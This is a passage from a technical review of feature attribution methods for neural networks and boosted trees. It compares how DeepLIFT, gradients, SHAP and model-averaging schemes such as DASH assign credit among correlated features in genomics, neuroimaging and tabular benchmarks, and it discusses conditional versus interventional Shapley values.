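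DeepLIFT located signals most accurately in time and in frequency. Plain gradients often highlighted the right features, but their maps barely changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights or labels. In the fMRI study, plain gradients had been among the best methods on the same kind of check. A gradient map that matches known brain activity may therefore partly reflect the data rather than what the network learned, and we can't tell from the fMRI result how often this happens elsewhere.

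The EEG study's spatial test comes closest to the problem of correlated groups. Electrical signals spread through the head, so every electrode picked up some of the signal and the correct map covered the whole scalp. GradCAM, which produces coarse maps from the last convolutional layer, matched this pattern better than DeepLIFT did, but its accuracy fell faster than that of other methods as the signal weakened. Coarse maps also have an advantage when the correct map is spread out, whereas GradCAM was poor at locating brief signals in time in the same study.

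Agreement between attribution methods is also weak evidence of biological validity. *MAC-Net* (2026) describes a network that predicts cognitive ability from fMRI. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient times input agreed strongly on which regions were important. The paper cautions that this agreement does not establish biological validity, because all three methods are gradient-based and were applied to one model with the same reference. It adds that credit can shift between highly correlated features with little effect on the predictions.

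### Finding variants planted in real genomes

In genetics, researchers can add variants with a known link to a trait. Reynolds and Pan (2025) did this in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, using data from the UK Biobank, a health database of about 500,000 people. They trained networks to predict height from more than half a million variants in about 300,000 participants.

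They then planted 400 artificial variants among the real ones. To make each one, they started from a hidden value z:

z = ρy + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

Here y is standardised height and ρ sets the strength of the association, which ranged from 0.018 to 0.070. They converted z into 0, 1 or 2 copies of a variant. A hundred variants were additive, so each copy added to the effect. Another hundred were dominant, so one copy was enough for the full effect, and a hundred were recessive, so two copies were needed. The last hundred formed 50 pairs, and the two variants in each pair had an effect only in combination.

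Next, they ranked all variants by mean absolute attribution. The table gives recall, the share of planted variants that ranked in the top 1% (5,530 variants).

| Effect | DeepLIFT | DeepLIFT with SmoothGrad | Plain gradients | GWAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dominant | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Recessive | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Interacting pairs | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

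Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP were within 0.01 of DeepLIFT throughout, with and without SmoothGrad. All the attribution methods were applied to the same network, so the gap on dominant variants can't come from what the network learned to use. The network responded to 99 of the 100 dominant variants strongly enough for plain gradients to rank them in the top 1%, but DeepLIFT ranked only 39 that high.

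A likely reason is the baseline, which set every variant to its most common value. Between 10% and 14% of people carried each dominant variant. Everyone else matched the baseline, so DeepLIFT gave the variant no credit for them. If 12% of people carry a variant, its value differs from the baseline by about 0.12 copies on average. For a variant whose rarer form makes up 30% of the copies in the population, the average difference is 0.6. DeepLIFT could therefore give this more common variant as much credit as the rarer one even if its slope were only a fifth as large, whereas plain gradients ignore the difference from the baseline. This is probably only part of the reason, since DeepLIFT found all the additive variants, some of which could have been just as rare.

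DeepLIFT's lower ranking isn't necessarily a mistake. A variant that few people carry changes few predictions, so its average contribution is small even if the network responds strongly to it. As with the two investments at the start, ranking features by sensitivity can give a different order than ranking them by contribution. A geneticist looking for associated variants may care more about sensitivity, while someone explaining a patient's risk score would want the contribution.

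Reynolds and Pan suggest that SmoothGrad helps by reducing noise in the gradients. SmoothGrad may also weaken the effect of distance from the baseline. Random noise moves every variant away from the baseline in every person, and these shifts don't fully cancel over a limited number of noisy copies. Taking absolute values turns the remainder into extra credit that depends on the slope, even for people who don't carry the variant. This would explain why smoothing helped DeepLIFT so much but hardly changed plain gradients.

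Most of the missing dominant variants ranked only a little lower. When Reynolds and Pan extended the list to the top 5%, or 27,650 variants, DeepLIFT's recall for dominant variants rose to 0.94. However, a longer list probably also contains a larger share of uninformative variants. Reynolds and Pan trained another network with one decoy for every real variant, made by shuffling genotypes between people, and used the decoys in each list to estimate what share of its real variants were likely to be informative. The estimate fell from 77% in the top 1% to 50% in the top 5% for DeepLIFT, and from 92% to 65% for plain gradients.

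To measure how stable the scores were, Reynolds and Pan trained ten more networks on the same real variants with different starting weights and data order. For each variant, they divided the standard deviation of its score across networks by its mean. The median ratio was 0.46 for DeepLIFT, 0.43 for DeepLIFT with SmoothGrad and 0.38 for plain gradients. Some of this variation could come from networks relying on different members of a linked group, but the ratio doesn't separate that from other effects of retraining.

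The recall figures also don't show whether methods under-credit correlated groups. Reynolds and Pan generated each single-effect variant from height plus independent noise, so the hidden values of even the two strongest would correlate at only about 0.005 (0.07 × 0.07). None was a near-copy of another or of a real neighbouring variant. The experiment therefore measured how often methods miss separate signals, and Reynolds and Pan say their simulation may not capture linkage disequilibrium. Adding ten near-copies of one variant would have shown whether a method ranks all, only one or none of them highly.

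### Comparing DeepLIFT with a genome-wide association study

Zhu, Ghose and colleagues (2026) made a more recent comparison using real disease associations. In *Multimodal deep learning enhances genomic risk prediction for cardiometabolic diseases*, they trained a network called DeepGP on UK Biobank data for eight conditions, including stroke and type 2 diabetes, then compared each variant's DeepLIFT score with its association in a GWAS of the training data.

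For coronary artery disease, the rank correlation between DeepLIFT scores and strength of association was 0.71 among variants that passed the usual strict GWAS threshold, but only about 0.03 among all variants with even a weak association. Several strongly associated locations had low DeepLIFT scores, especially for atherosclerosis, coronary artery disease and heart attack. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the network may rely less on these locations once it has correlated variants and other information.

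That is plausible, but low scores alone can't establish it. In the height data, DeepLIFT gave low ranks to variants that the network clearly responded to. Zhu and colleagues also removed much of the redundancy before training. From each group of linked variants, they kept the one with the strongest association and dropped others whose squared correlation with it exceeded 0.7, which cut about 13 million variants to roughly 100,000 per disease. The dropped variants could not receive credit, so data preparation caused part of the concentration. The remaining variants could still have correlations of up to about 0.84, high enough for the network to substitute one for another.

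### SHAP beside correlation maps

In *Latent Space Projections and Atlases, a Cautionary Tale in Deep Neuroimaging*, Gorriz, Segovia and colleagues (2026) compared SHAP with a correlation analysis of the same brains. They used scans from 818 people, of whom 229 were healthy, 401 had mild cognitive impairment and 188 had Alzheimer's disease. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a scan and then reconstructs it, and correlated its compressed features with the amount of grey matter in each of 116 brain regions.

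In people whose mild impairment later became Alzheimer's disease, a statistically corrected version of the correlation analysis highlighted several regions that also ranked highly in Alzheimer's patients. SHAP gave less importance to the main regions involved in neurodegeneration. Gorriz and colleagues warn that SHAP may discard a region when variance it shares with other regions masks its importance.

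Their comparison can't isolate that effect, because the two analyses explain different things. SHAP explained a random forest rather than the autoencoder itself. The random forest, a model made of many decision trees, predicted how badly the autoencoder would reconstruct a person's scan. A region could be closely related to the compressed features without helping to predict reconstruction errors, so the two maps could differ even if no regions were correlated.

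Correlation maps can also include too much. Gorriz and colleagues point out that with 300 people, a correlation of 0.11 is statistically significant but explains only about 1.2% of the variance. When they compared healthy people with Alzheimer's patients, all 116 regions passed their own stricter test for the first two principal components of the compressed features. Such a map won't miss any regions, but it gives a neuroscientist no help in choosing which to study. (Activation patterns, which correlate features with a model's output instead of its internal features, come up later.)

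### Did the method miss a region, or did the network ignore it?

When a map leaves out a region that other evidence links to a disease, the attribution method may have failed, or the network may not have used the region. The same uncertainty arises when a map highlights an unexpected region. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, give the example of a network trained to predict the volume of the hippocampus. The network could do this indirectly from the size of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. A map that highlights the ventricles could then be wrong, or it could correctly show that the network used this shortcut.

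Siegel and colleagues removed this ambiguity by changing the prediction target. Using scans from about 45,000 people in the UK Biobank, they measured the size, thickness or brightness of a brain region, then subtracted the part they could predict from other regions through shared factors such as head size and ageing. When they erased the target region from the scans, networks could no longer predict this remainder. Any credit outside that region therefore had to be an attribution error.

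In these tests, GradCAM often pointed to the wrong place, and LRP with its standard settings highlighted unrelated regions. SmoothGrad was consistently accurate. Siegel and colleagues also found gradient times input and DeepLIFT reliable, but preferred SmoothGrad because it needs no baseline. In a brain scan, a value of 0 usually means there is no brain tissue at that point, and they consider the average scan an arbitrary baseline. The ranking was roughly reversed on ordinary photographs, where GradCAM and LRP did well and SmoothGrad did worse.

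This is good evidence that gradient methods can locate a signal with only one source. It is weaker evidence of how they treat a correlated group, because the researchers had removed the correlations between regions from the target. Their main score was the share of credit that fell inside the correct region. A map that put all its credit on one voxel of that region would score 100%, even if the network used every voxel in it.

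With an ordinary target, researchers could instead remove regions from the input. Suppose a map credits region A and omits region B, although a GLM links both to the disease. Removing B with A in place, and again after removing A, would help to separate the possibilities:

| What the network does with B | Remove B while A is present | Remove B after removing A |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | No change | No change |
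| Uses it only as a substitute for A | Little or no change | Large change |
| Adds its signal to A's | Change | Change |

Giving B zero credit is right in the first case and wrong in the last. In the middle case, as with the smaller input to the larger-of-two function, whether zero is right depends on what a researcher wants from the map. If only B were removed, a substitute would look much like a region the network ignores.

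Thomas and colleagues removed the highest-ranked voxels, which tests whether the credited regions mattered but not whether the uncredited regions could have replaced them. Even if the network ignored a region, training a second network on that region alone could show whether it carries information about the disease.

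## Averaging explanations over many trained models

Training the same kind of network again may produce one that predicts just as well but ranks the genes differently, so a gene missing from the first network's top ten may appear in the second's. Averaging the attributions of many such networks is a simple way to recover features that any one of them missed.

### Equally good models that rank features differently

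Formally, the Rashomon set contains every model f whose average loss L is within a tolerance ε of the best achievable:

L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε

The Rashomon effect is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The statistician Leo Breiman applied the term to models in 2001.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are standardised features with correlation ρ, and the best linear model gives each a weight of 0.5. Moving an amount d of weight from x₂ to x₁ changes the prediction by d(x₁ − x₂), which raises the mean squared error by

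2(1 − ρ)d²

At a correlation of 0.98, moving all the weight to x₁ (d = 0.5) adds only 0.01 to the error, about 1% of the variance of the best prediction. With a tolerance of 0.01, the set therefore includes x₁ alone, x₂ alone and every split between them. The same tolerance allows weights between 0.28 and 0.72 at a correlation of 0.9, and only between 0.4 and 0.6 at a correlation of 0.5. At high correlation, the error changes little with the difference between the two weights, which is also why gradient descent learns that difference slowly.

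The best weights here are equal, so even a tiny tolerance admits models that rank the features in opposite orders. If the best weights were 0.6 and 0.4, reversing the order would require shifting more than 0.1 of weight from one feature to the other. That shift would raise the loss by at least 0.01 at a correlation of 0.5, but by only 0.0004 at 0.98. Reversals are therefore most likely when two features are highly correlated and similarly important.

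### Why one ranking cannot suit every model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a theorem about rankings of such features. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's attribution for j is larger.
- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model.
- A ranking is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of integrated gradients, which concerns sums.)

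The theorem assumes that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, at least one model gives j more credit than k and at least one other gives k more credit than j. Under that assumption, no ranking can have all three properties.

The proof takes a model f that relies more on feature j than on feature k, and a model f′ that relies more on k than on j. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say j above k. A stable ranking keeps that order for f′, but a ranking faithful to f′ must put k above j, which is a contradiction.

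A computer proof checker has confirmed the proof, but the theorem follows almost directly from its assumption that retrained models rank features differently, since one fixed ranking can't match two different ones. The theorem is useful only to the extent that retrained models do disagree in practice.

Equally accurate models can rank two features, x₁ and x₂, in opposite orders if the features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. If a model gives x₁ more credit, swapping its two inputs produces an equally accurate model that gives x₂ more credit. If training is equally likely to produce either model, and never gives the two features exactly equal credit, any fixed ranking of them will be wrong for half of the trained models.

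The theorem also doesn't account for the size of a disagreement. Two linear models with weights (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505) rank the two features in opposite orders, just as models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) do. But the attributions themselves barely differ between the first two models, while they differ completely between the second two.

When two features are near-copies, a ranking can't be faithful, complete and stable across training runs all at once. A ranking taken from one model is faithful and complete, but may change when the model is retrained. Allowing ties gives up completeness and can make the ranking stable. If nobody retrains the model, the conflict doesn't arise because the ranking stays the same, but the order of the near-copies is still weak evidence about the disease or market being modeled.

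### How often retrained models disagree

Caraker and colleagues tested this on a standard dataset of 569 breast tumour samples with 30 features, such as the area and perimeter of cell nuclei. They trained 20 neural networks and compared the order of the two features in each of the 435 possible pairs. The order reversed more than 10% of the time in 380 pairs (87%).

Some reversals could have come from the attribution method, Kernel SHAP, which draws random samples. To measure this, Caraker and colleagues kept one network fixed and explained it 20 times with different background samples of 50 cases. Only 11% of pairs then passed the same 10% mark, and 4% did with 200 background cases. The largest perimeter and the largest area, whose correlation is 0.98, reversed 40% of the time between networks but never when only the background sample changed.

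This is good evidence that retraining matters, but the 87% should be interpreted cautiously. The experiment used Kernel SHAP, which doesn't use gradients, and didn't test DeepLIFT or integrated gradients. Each training run also used a different split into training and test data. In a similar experiment with boosted trees, fixing the split reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102, but there is no equivalent figure for the networks.

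At least 359 of the 380 unstable pairs had a correlation of 0.9 or lower, since only 21 of all 435 pairs are above 0.9. Most of the unstable pairs were therefore not near-copies. Two features that have little effect on a network's output can easily swap places near the bottom of the ranking, whatever their correlation.

Strong correlation alone is not enough to cause reversals. In the boosted-tree experiment, mean area and mean concave points had a correlation of 0.82 but reversed only 2% of the time, because one was clearly more important. On a dataset of about 32,000 loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable.

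A wider survey covered 77 public datasets, with 20 boosted-tree models for each. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 reversed more than 10% of the time. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more. Part of that difference arises because datasets with more features have many more pairs, and a single unstable pair is enough for a dataset to be counted.

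### First-mover bias in boosted trees

*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proposes a mechanism, specific to boosted trees, that concentrates credit on one of two nearly identical features. When the first tree chooses between them, a tiny numerical difference decides the choice. Each later tree fits the errors that the earlier ones left, and those errors slightly favour the chosen feature. Later trees therefore keep choosing it, and its small advantage grows over thousands of trees.

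That last step isn't inevitable. In a linear version of boosting, suppose both features have a covariance of 1 with the errors and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. A step on x₁ with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers x₁'s covariance with the errors to 0.90, but x₂'s only to 0.91. The next step would therefore use x₂, and later steps would alternate between the two. Trees fit step functions and may behave differently, so the experiments matter more than the verbal argument.

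In one simulation with groups of five correlated features, credit became more concentrated as a single model gained trees. When the same total number of trees was divided among independently trained models, the concentration of their averaged credit stayed flat. A simple formula in the theorem paper predicts that at a correlation of 0.9, the first-chosen feature will be used 5.3 times as often as another in its group. The measured ratios still showed concentration but were much lower, between 1.3 and 2.5 depending on tree depth.

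Caraker and colleagues also trained single models with about 15,000 trees. Of the four main methods, this one gave the least consistent feature rankings between repeated runs at every level of correlation. This was true even when the features were uncorrelated, and the models' predictions were also worse, so something besides first-mover bias must have contributed.

Neural networks have no first feature in this sense, because gradient descent updates all the weights together. They differ between runs largely because of random starting weights and the order of the data. Boosted trees trained on the same data without random sampling of rows or columns give the same ranking whatever the random seed, so this agreement shows only that training involved no randomness.

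### The DASH procedure

DASH, short for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP, averages explanations over models that reached their choices independently. The full procedure for boosted trees has five steps:

1. Train 200 models with randomly chosen settings. Each tree sees only 10% to 50% of the features, so different models have to use different members of a correlated group.
2. Keep the models whose validation score is close to the best.
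3. Start with the best model and repeatedly add the one whose pattern of feature importance is least like those already chosen. Stop at 30 models, or earlier if the remaining ones are too similar.
4. Compute SHAP values for each chosen model on the same held-out cases, and average them case by case.
5. Report how much the models disagree about each feature.

The theorem paper uses the name for a simpler method, which retrains a model with different seeds and averages each feature's mean absolute attribution. Taking absolute values before averaging across models changes the result. For the input (1, 1), the models 2x₁ − x₂ and 2x₂ − x₁ have attributions of (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Averaging these with their signs gives (0.5, 0.5), while averaging their absolute values gives (1.5, 1.5) because positive and negative attributions no longer cancel.

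To measure stability, Caraker and colleagues repeated each method 50 times and calculated the average rank correlation between the resulting rankings. A score of 1 means every run gave the same ranking. In the simulated data in the table, features within each group had a correlation of 0.9.

| Data | Best of 30 tuned models | Average of 30 retrained models | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
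| Simulated, nonlinear | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| Californian house prices | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

Plain retraining accounts for most of the improvement. DASH did better on the breast cancer and superconductor data, but its search for dissimilar models seems to have contributed little. Choosing models at random from those that passed the accuracy filter gave 0.919 on breast cancer, almost as high as DASH's score. On superconductors, averaging the most accurate models gave 0.976, higher than DASH's score.

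The very low score of 0.376 also has more than one cause. Each run of the single-model method chose the best of 30 combinations of settings, so tree depth or learning rate could differ between runs. Searching 200 combinations instead lowered the score to 0.339.

A stable ranking can still be wrong. In the linear simulation, DASH also agreed with the "true" importance of the features better than a single model did, but the researchers had defined true importance as an equal split within each correlated group. The result therefore shows that DASH shares credit evenly, but doesn't establish whether an even split is correct.

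### How many models are enough

The theorem paper recommends averaging explanations over at least 25 models, and reports that this brought reversals below 1% on simulated data with four groups of five features. In another of its simulations, with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced reversals from 18.7% to 3.7%.

The largest perimeter and largest area in the breast cancer data were much harder to separate. For boosted trees, averaging more models changed their reversal rate as follows:

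| Models averaged | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals | 44.8% | 43.8% | 45.2% | 29.8% | 0% |

The final zero is probably automatic because the researchers trained only 50 models for this test, so every group of 50 different models is the same group.

The slow progress makes sense in light of a formula for the chance that an average of M models puts two features in the wrong order:

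reversal rate ≈ Φ(−(Δ/σ)√M)

Here Δ is the true average difference in credit, σ is how much that difference varies between models, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the perimeter and area, Δ/σ is about 0.15. It would take about 120 models to reduce the rate to 5% and about 240 to reduce it to 1%.

If two features are exactly interchangeable, Δ is zero and the rate stays at 50% however many models are averaged, because the features have no correct order. Caraker and colleagues therefore suggest reporting a tie when the observed difference is less than 1.96 times its standard error, σ/√M. At 25 models, the typical difference between perimeter and area is only 0.75 standard errors, so these two features would usually tie.

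To save compute, a researcher can start with five models and train more only if the ranking within important pairs of features remains unclear. Caraker and colleagues estimate that this would take about 12 models on average. The approach is better for learning which rankings to trust than for settling every close pair.

### Ensembles of gene-expression models

The tests of DASH used boosted trees, but an earlier project called EXPRESS also averaged neural networks and applied gradient-based methods to them. Janizek (2022), in *Understanding Biomedical Machine Learning Models*, describes a benchmark of 240 datasets. The features were either independent, arranged in correlated groups, or real gene activity from leukaemia patients. The researchers generated outcomes with four functions, from a simple sum to products and on-off combinations, and made 20 datasets for each pairing of feature type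 and function. They knew which features determined each outcome, so they could measure how early those features appeared in a ranking. A score of 0 meant the ranking was no better than a random order, and 1 meant it was perfect.

Every method was perfect when the features were independent and the outcome was a simple sum, but all did poorly with real gene activity and nonlinear outcomes. Their scores there also varied widely between datasets.

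Accuracy could help to choose between types of model, but it didn't help much in picking the neural network with the best explanation. On two of the correlated datasets, Janizek and the other researchers trained 20 neural networks, 20 boosted-tree models and 20 linear models on resampled data. Across all 60, models with lower prediction error tended to produce better rankings (correlations of −0.77 and −0.82). Within each type of model, the relationship disappeared. For neural networks, the correlations were 0.02 and −0.22, neither statistically significant.

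Explaining an ensemble of models did help. It identified more of the true features on average, and the results varied less. The average similarity between attributions from different resamples rose from 0.77 to 0.98, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. The improvement also appeared with DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, so this result is more relevant to gradient-based attribution than the breast cancer experiment.

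Ensembles in this benchmark put more weight on a small set of important features and less on their correlates. This seems opposite to what DASH does because the data were different. In the benchmark, a few chosen genes determined the outcome and their correlates had no effect of their own. Different models relied on different irrelevant correlates, so averaging reduced the credit given to each correlate but not the credit given to the true genes. If ten genes are equally informative, the same averaging spreads credit over all ten.

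Janizek applied EXPRESS to tumour cells from 285 leukaemia patients to find genes that predict whether two drugs work better together than expected. Boosted trees were more accurate than the alternatives in 53 of 60 comparisons, so the researchers kept adding boosted-tree models until the attributions stabilised, at 100 models. Many of the leading genes had known links to the development of blood cells. The researchers had no list of true genes to check against, so they could show that the result was plausible and stable, but not that it was complete.

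### When the average describes no model in use

The obvious drawback of averaging over many models is the extra training. In the simulations, DASH took about 140 seconds per run, compared with 44 for choosing the best of 30 models and 234 for averaging 30 retrained ones. That is manageable for small boosted-tree models, but training 25 copies of a large neural network can take 25 times as much compute as training one.

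The average explanation may also not describe the model that people use. Suppose a bank's model uses only income, while an equally accurate one uses only the ratio of debt to income. Averaging their attributions gives each feature half the credit. If the bank's income data failed, its model would lose all its signal, not half.

Caraker and colleagues simulated a similar problem with 10,000 loan applications and five correlated kinds of income. For 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for the rejection depended on which of 25 models the lender used. DASH gave every applicant a consistent reason. But an applicant who asks why this lender's model rejected them needs the reason for that model's decision, even if another model would have rejected them for a different reason.

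An averaged explanation is faithful to the model in use if the ensemble itself makes the predictions. Shapley values and integrated gradients are both linear in the model, so the attribution of an averaged output equals the average of the individual attributions, provided the baseline or background cases are the same. However, each prediction then requires running every member of the ensemble.

### Errors that every model shares

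The average attribution over M independently trained models has variance σ²/M around the expected attribution, where σ² is the variance for a single model. Averaging over more models therefore reduces the effect of random differences between them, but it doesn't correct errors they share, because those errors are also in the expected attribution.

In the simplicity-bias experiment, for example, averaging explanations over networks trained in the same way would still give almost no credit to the 249 features the networks did not use. Varying the settings, as DASH does, could help if some settings made the models use other features, but it can't be relied on to help.

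Averaging also cannot remove an error that the attribution rule makes in every network. If every network computes the larger of two positive features, integrated gradients gives no credit to a feature that is always slightly smaller than the other. DeepLIFT scores in the height study varied considerably between retrained networks, but averaging them would not remove the effect of a baseline that all the networks shared.

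### From concentration to dilution

Suppose ten genes are copies of one another, and in each trained network one of them, chosen at random, gets a credit of 1 and the other nine get none. An unrelated gene gets 0.2 in every network. In any single network, one of the ten copies ranks first. When the credits are averaged over many networks, each copy gets only about 0.1, as it would if one network used all ten equally, and the unrelated gene outranks them.

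Averaging has removed the false differences in importance between the copies, but it has also made the group harder to see for anyone who doesn't already know its members.

Disagreement between models might help identify features in correlated groups. Caraker and colleagues divide the variation in each feature's attributions by its average importance, and suggest that features with high scores for both importance and variation probably belong to such groups. In their simulations, however, the index mainly separated important features from unimportant ones. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.95, the average index rose from 0.29 to 0.46 for informative features and from 0.91 to 1.84 for uninformative ones. A high index therefore does not reliably indicate correlation without a separate check on importance.

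Another sign that features are copies is that one tends to gain credit when another loses it. With two copies and only one receiving credit in each network, their credits have a correlation of −1 across networks, which is easy to spot. In a group of k copies, the correlation is only −1/(k − 1), or about −0.11 for ten genes. With 25 networks, chance alone commonly produces correlations of 0.2 in either direction, so a correlation of −0.11 would be indistinguishable from chance. Correlations between the genes' values are much easier to measure, because they come from the patients' data and require no retraining.

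## Shapley values that account for correlation

Correlations between features can also enter the attribution rule itself, with no need to train more models. Conditional Shapley values do this by filling in absent features differently. Writing E for an average over the data, the two versions define the output for a set S of present features as

interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

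If a patient's weight is present and their waist size is absent, the interventional version averages over everyone's waist sizes, while the conditional version averages only over the waist sizes of people with that weight. Some papers call conditional values "observational".

### Credit for a feature the model does not use

Take the model f = x₁, with two standardised Gaussian features whose correlation is 0.8, and explain its output at (1, 1). People whose x₂ is 1 have an average x₁ of 0.8, so under the conditional version x₂ alone raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8:

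| Features present | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With interventional filling, x₁ adds 1 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so the credits are (1, 0). With conditional filling, x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, which averages to 0.6. x₂ adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 0.4.

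The same steps work for any input and any correlation ρ:

φ₁ = ½x₁ + ½(x₁ − ρx₂) = x₁ − ρx₂/2

φ₂ = ½ρx₂ + ½(x₁ − x₁) = ρx₂/2

When ρ is 0, x₂ gets no credit and the two versions agree. When x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 and ρ = 0.8, the conditional version gives x₁ a credit of 1.4 and x₂ a credit of −0.4, because a low x₂ usually goes with a low output.

Conditional values also depend less on how a model happens to divide its weight. These four linear models all output 1 at (1, 1):

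| Model | Interventional credits | Conditional credits |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| x₂ | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| ½x₁ + ½x₂ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 2, −1 | 0.8, 0.2 |

For weights w₁ and w₂, the two conditional credits at (1, 1) differ by (1 − ρ)(w₁ − w₂), which here is a fifth of the interventional difference. If the features are exact copies, the difference is zero and all four models get (0.5, 0.5), which removes the concentration of credit caused by accidents of training.

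Dilution remains, because ten identical genes split their credit ten ways even if the model uses only one of them.

The relationship between features doesn't have to be linear. In the simplicity-bias experiment, any one of the 250 features is enough to determine the label, and so the network's prediction. Exact conditional Shapley values for the predicted class would therefore give each feature about 1/250 of the credit, while interventional values would give all of it to the one feature the network used.

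### The dispute over the model and the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, object to crediting a feature that has no effect on the model's output. Their example is also f = x₁, where x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and both can be 0 or 1. When both are 1, the prediction is ½ above its average of ½, and x₂ gets half of that difference, a conditional Shapley value of ¼.

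Shapley values are supposed to give zero credit to a participant who contributes nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that this guarantee applies to contributions to v(S). Because x₂ changes the conditional v(S), the guarantee doesn't require its credit to be zero, even if x₂ doesn't change f.

Janzing and colleagues argue for interventional values on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into a program. The real features may affect one another, but the entered numbers are what cause the output, and changing one of them leaves the others alone. Absent inputs should therefore keep their usual distribution, regardless of the values of the present ones. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and treated independence between features as a simplifying approximation. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should be defined by the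 formula this approximation gives, instead of by conditional expectations.

The main reply is that interventional values depend on how a model behaves on impossible inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) describes a model whose third feature is always the product of the first two. If x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 3, then x₃ must be 6, but the calculation might replace that 6 with −1 from a background case. The training data contained no such case, so the model's output there may be arbitrary. The paper also cites an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP creates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

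Kumar and colleagues don't favor conditional values either. They call the choice a "catch-22", partly because conditional credits depend on which features the analyst includes. Suppose f = x₁x₂, where the two features are independent with mean 0. At (1, 1), each gets a credit of ½, because neither changes the expected output without the other. If we add x₃, an exact copy of x₂ that the model doesn't use, the conditional credits become ⅔ for x₁ and ⅙ each for x₂ and x₃. The model is the same, but x₁ has gained credit, and x₂ and its copy together get ⅓, less than the ½ x₂ had alone. Interventional credits would not change.

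In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that each version suits a different purpose. Interventional values show how the output responds to the numbers entered into the model, while conditional values show how much a measurement helps us predict the output.

Chen and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a linear model of five-year mortality, trained on US health survey data. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). BMI got no interventional credit, but it got conditional credit because it correlates with features in the model. Conditional credit could also reveal that a lender's model relies on substitutes for a protected characteristic it officially excludes, although they note that ordinary correlation analysis could do this too.

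For loans, they trained a logistic regression to predict default and changed each applicant's features to the average, starting with those that had raised the predicted risk most. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result follows almost automatically from the test, because the log-odds are a linear function of the features, and in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly how much the output falls when that feature is set to its mean. The experiment illustrates what interventional values measure, but it isn't independent evidence that they are better.

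Their gene experiment is more informative. They took real gene activity from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and fitted a lasso. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes at each point in the ranking than interventional values, presumably because the lasso had replaced some of the true genes with correlated ones.

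However, interventional values did about as well when Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated genes. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds. For a linear model of gene activity, changing the training penalty is therefore the faster remedy. Chen and colleagues left open whether this holds for neural networks.

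### Estimating the conditional expectation

Besides sampling sets of present features, a conditional Shapley calculation needs to know how the absent features are distributed given each of those sets.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, extended Kernel SHAP with several ways to estimate these distributions. The simplest assumes that all the features together follow a Gaussian distribution. The absent features then have the mean

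μ_rest + Σ_rest,S × Σ_S,S⁻¹ × (x_S − μ_S)

where μ contains the features' means and Σ their covariances. For two standardised features this is just ρx₂, which gave the 0.8 above. The method draws many sets of absent values around this mean, runs the model on each, and averages the outputs.

If features are skewed or have heavy tails, a Gaussian copula may fit better. It converts each feature's values to a Gaussian scale by rank, fills in the absent values on that scale, and converts them back. This allows each feature's distribution to have any shape but still assumes that the dependence between features is Gaussian.

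A third method makes no such assumption. It takes absent values from real training cases and gives more weight to cases whose present features resemble those of the case being explained. If the weighting is too strict, few cases count and the estimates are noisy. Loosening it too far reduces the method to ordinary Kernel SHAP. When many features are present, hardly any training case is close on all of them, so Aas and colleagues suggest using this method when few features are present and a Gaussian or copula otherwise.

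In simulations with three Gaussian features and a linear model, all their methods were more accurate than the original Kernel SHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. But they measured accuracy against exact conditional values, and someone who agrees with Janzing and colleagues would say that Kernel SHAP estimates a different quantity.

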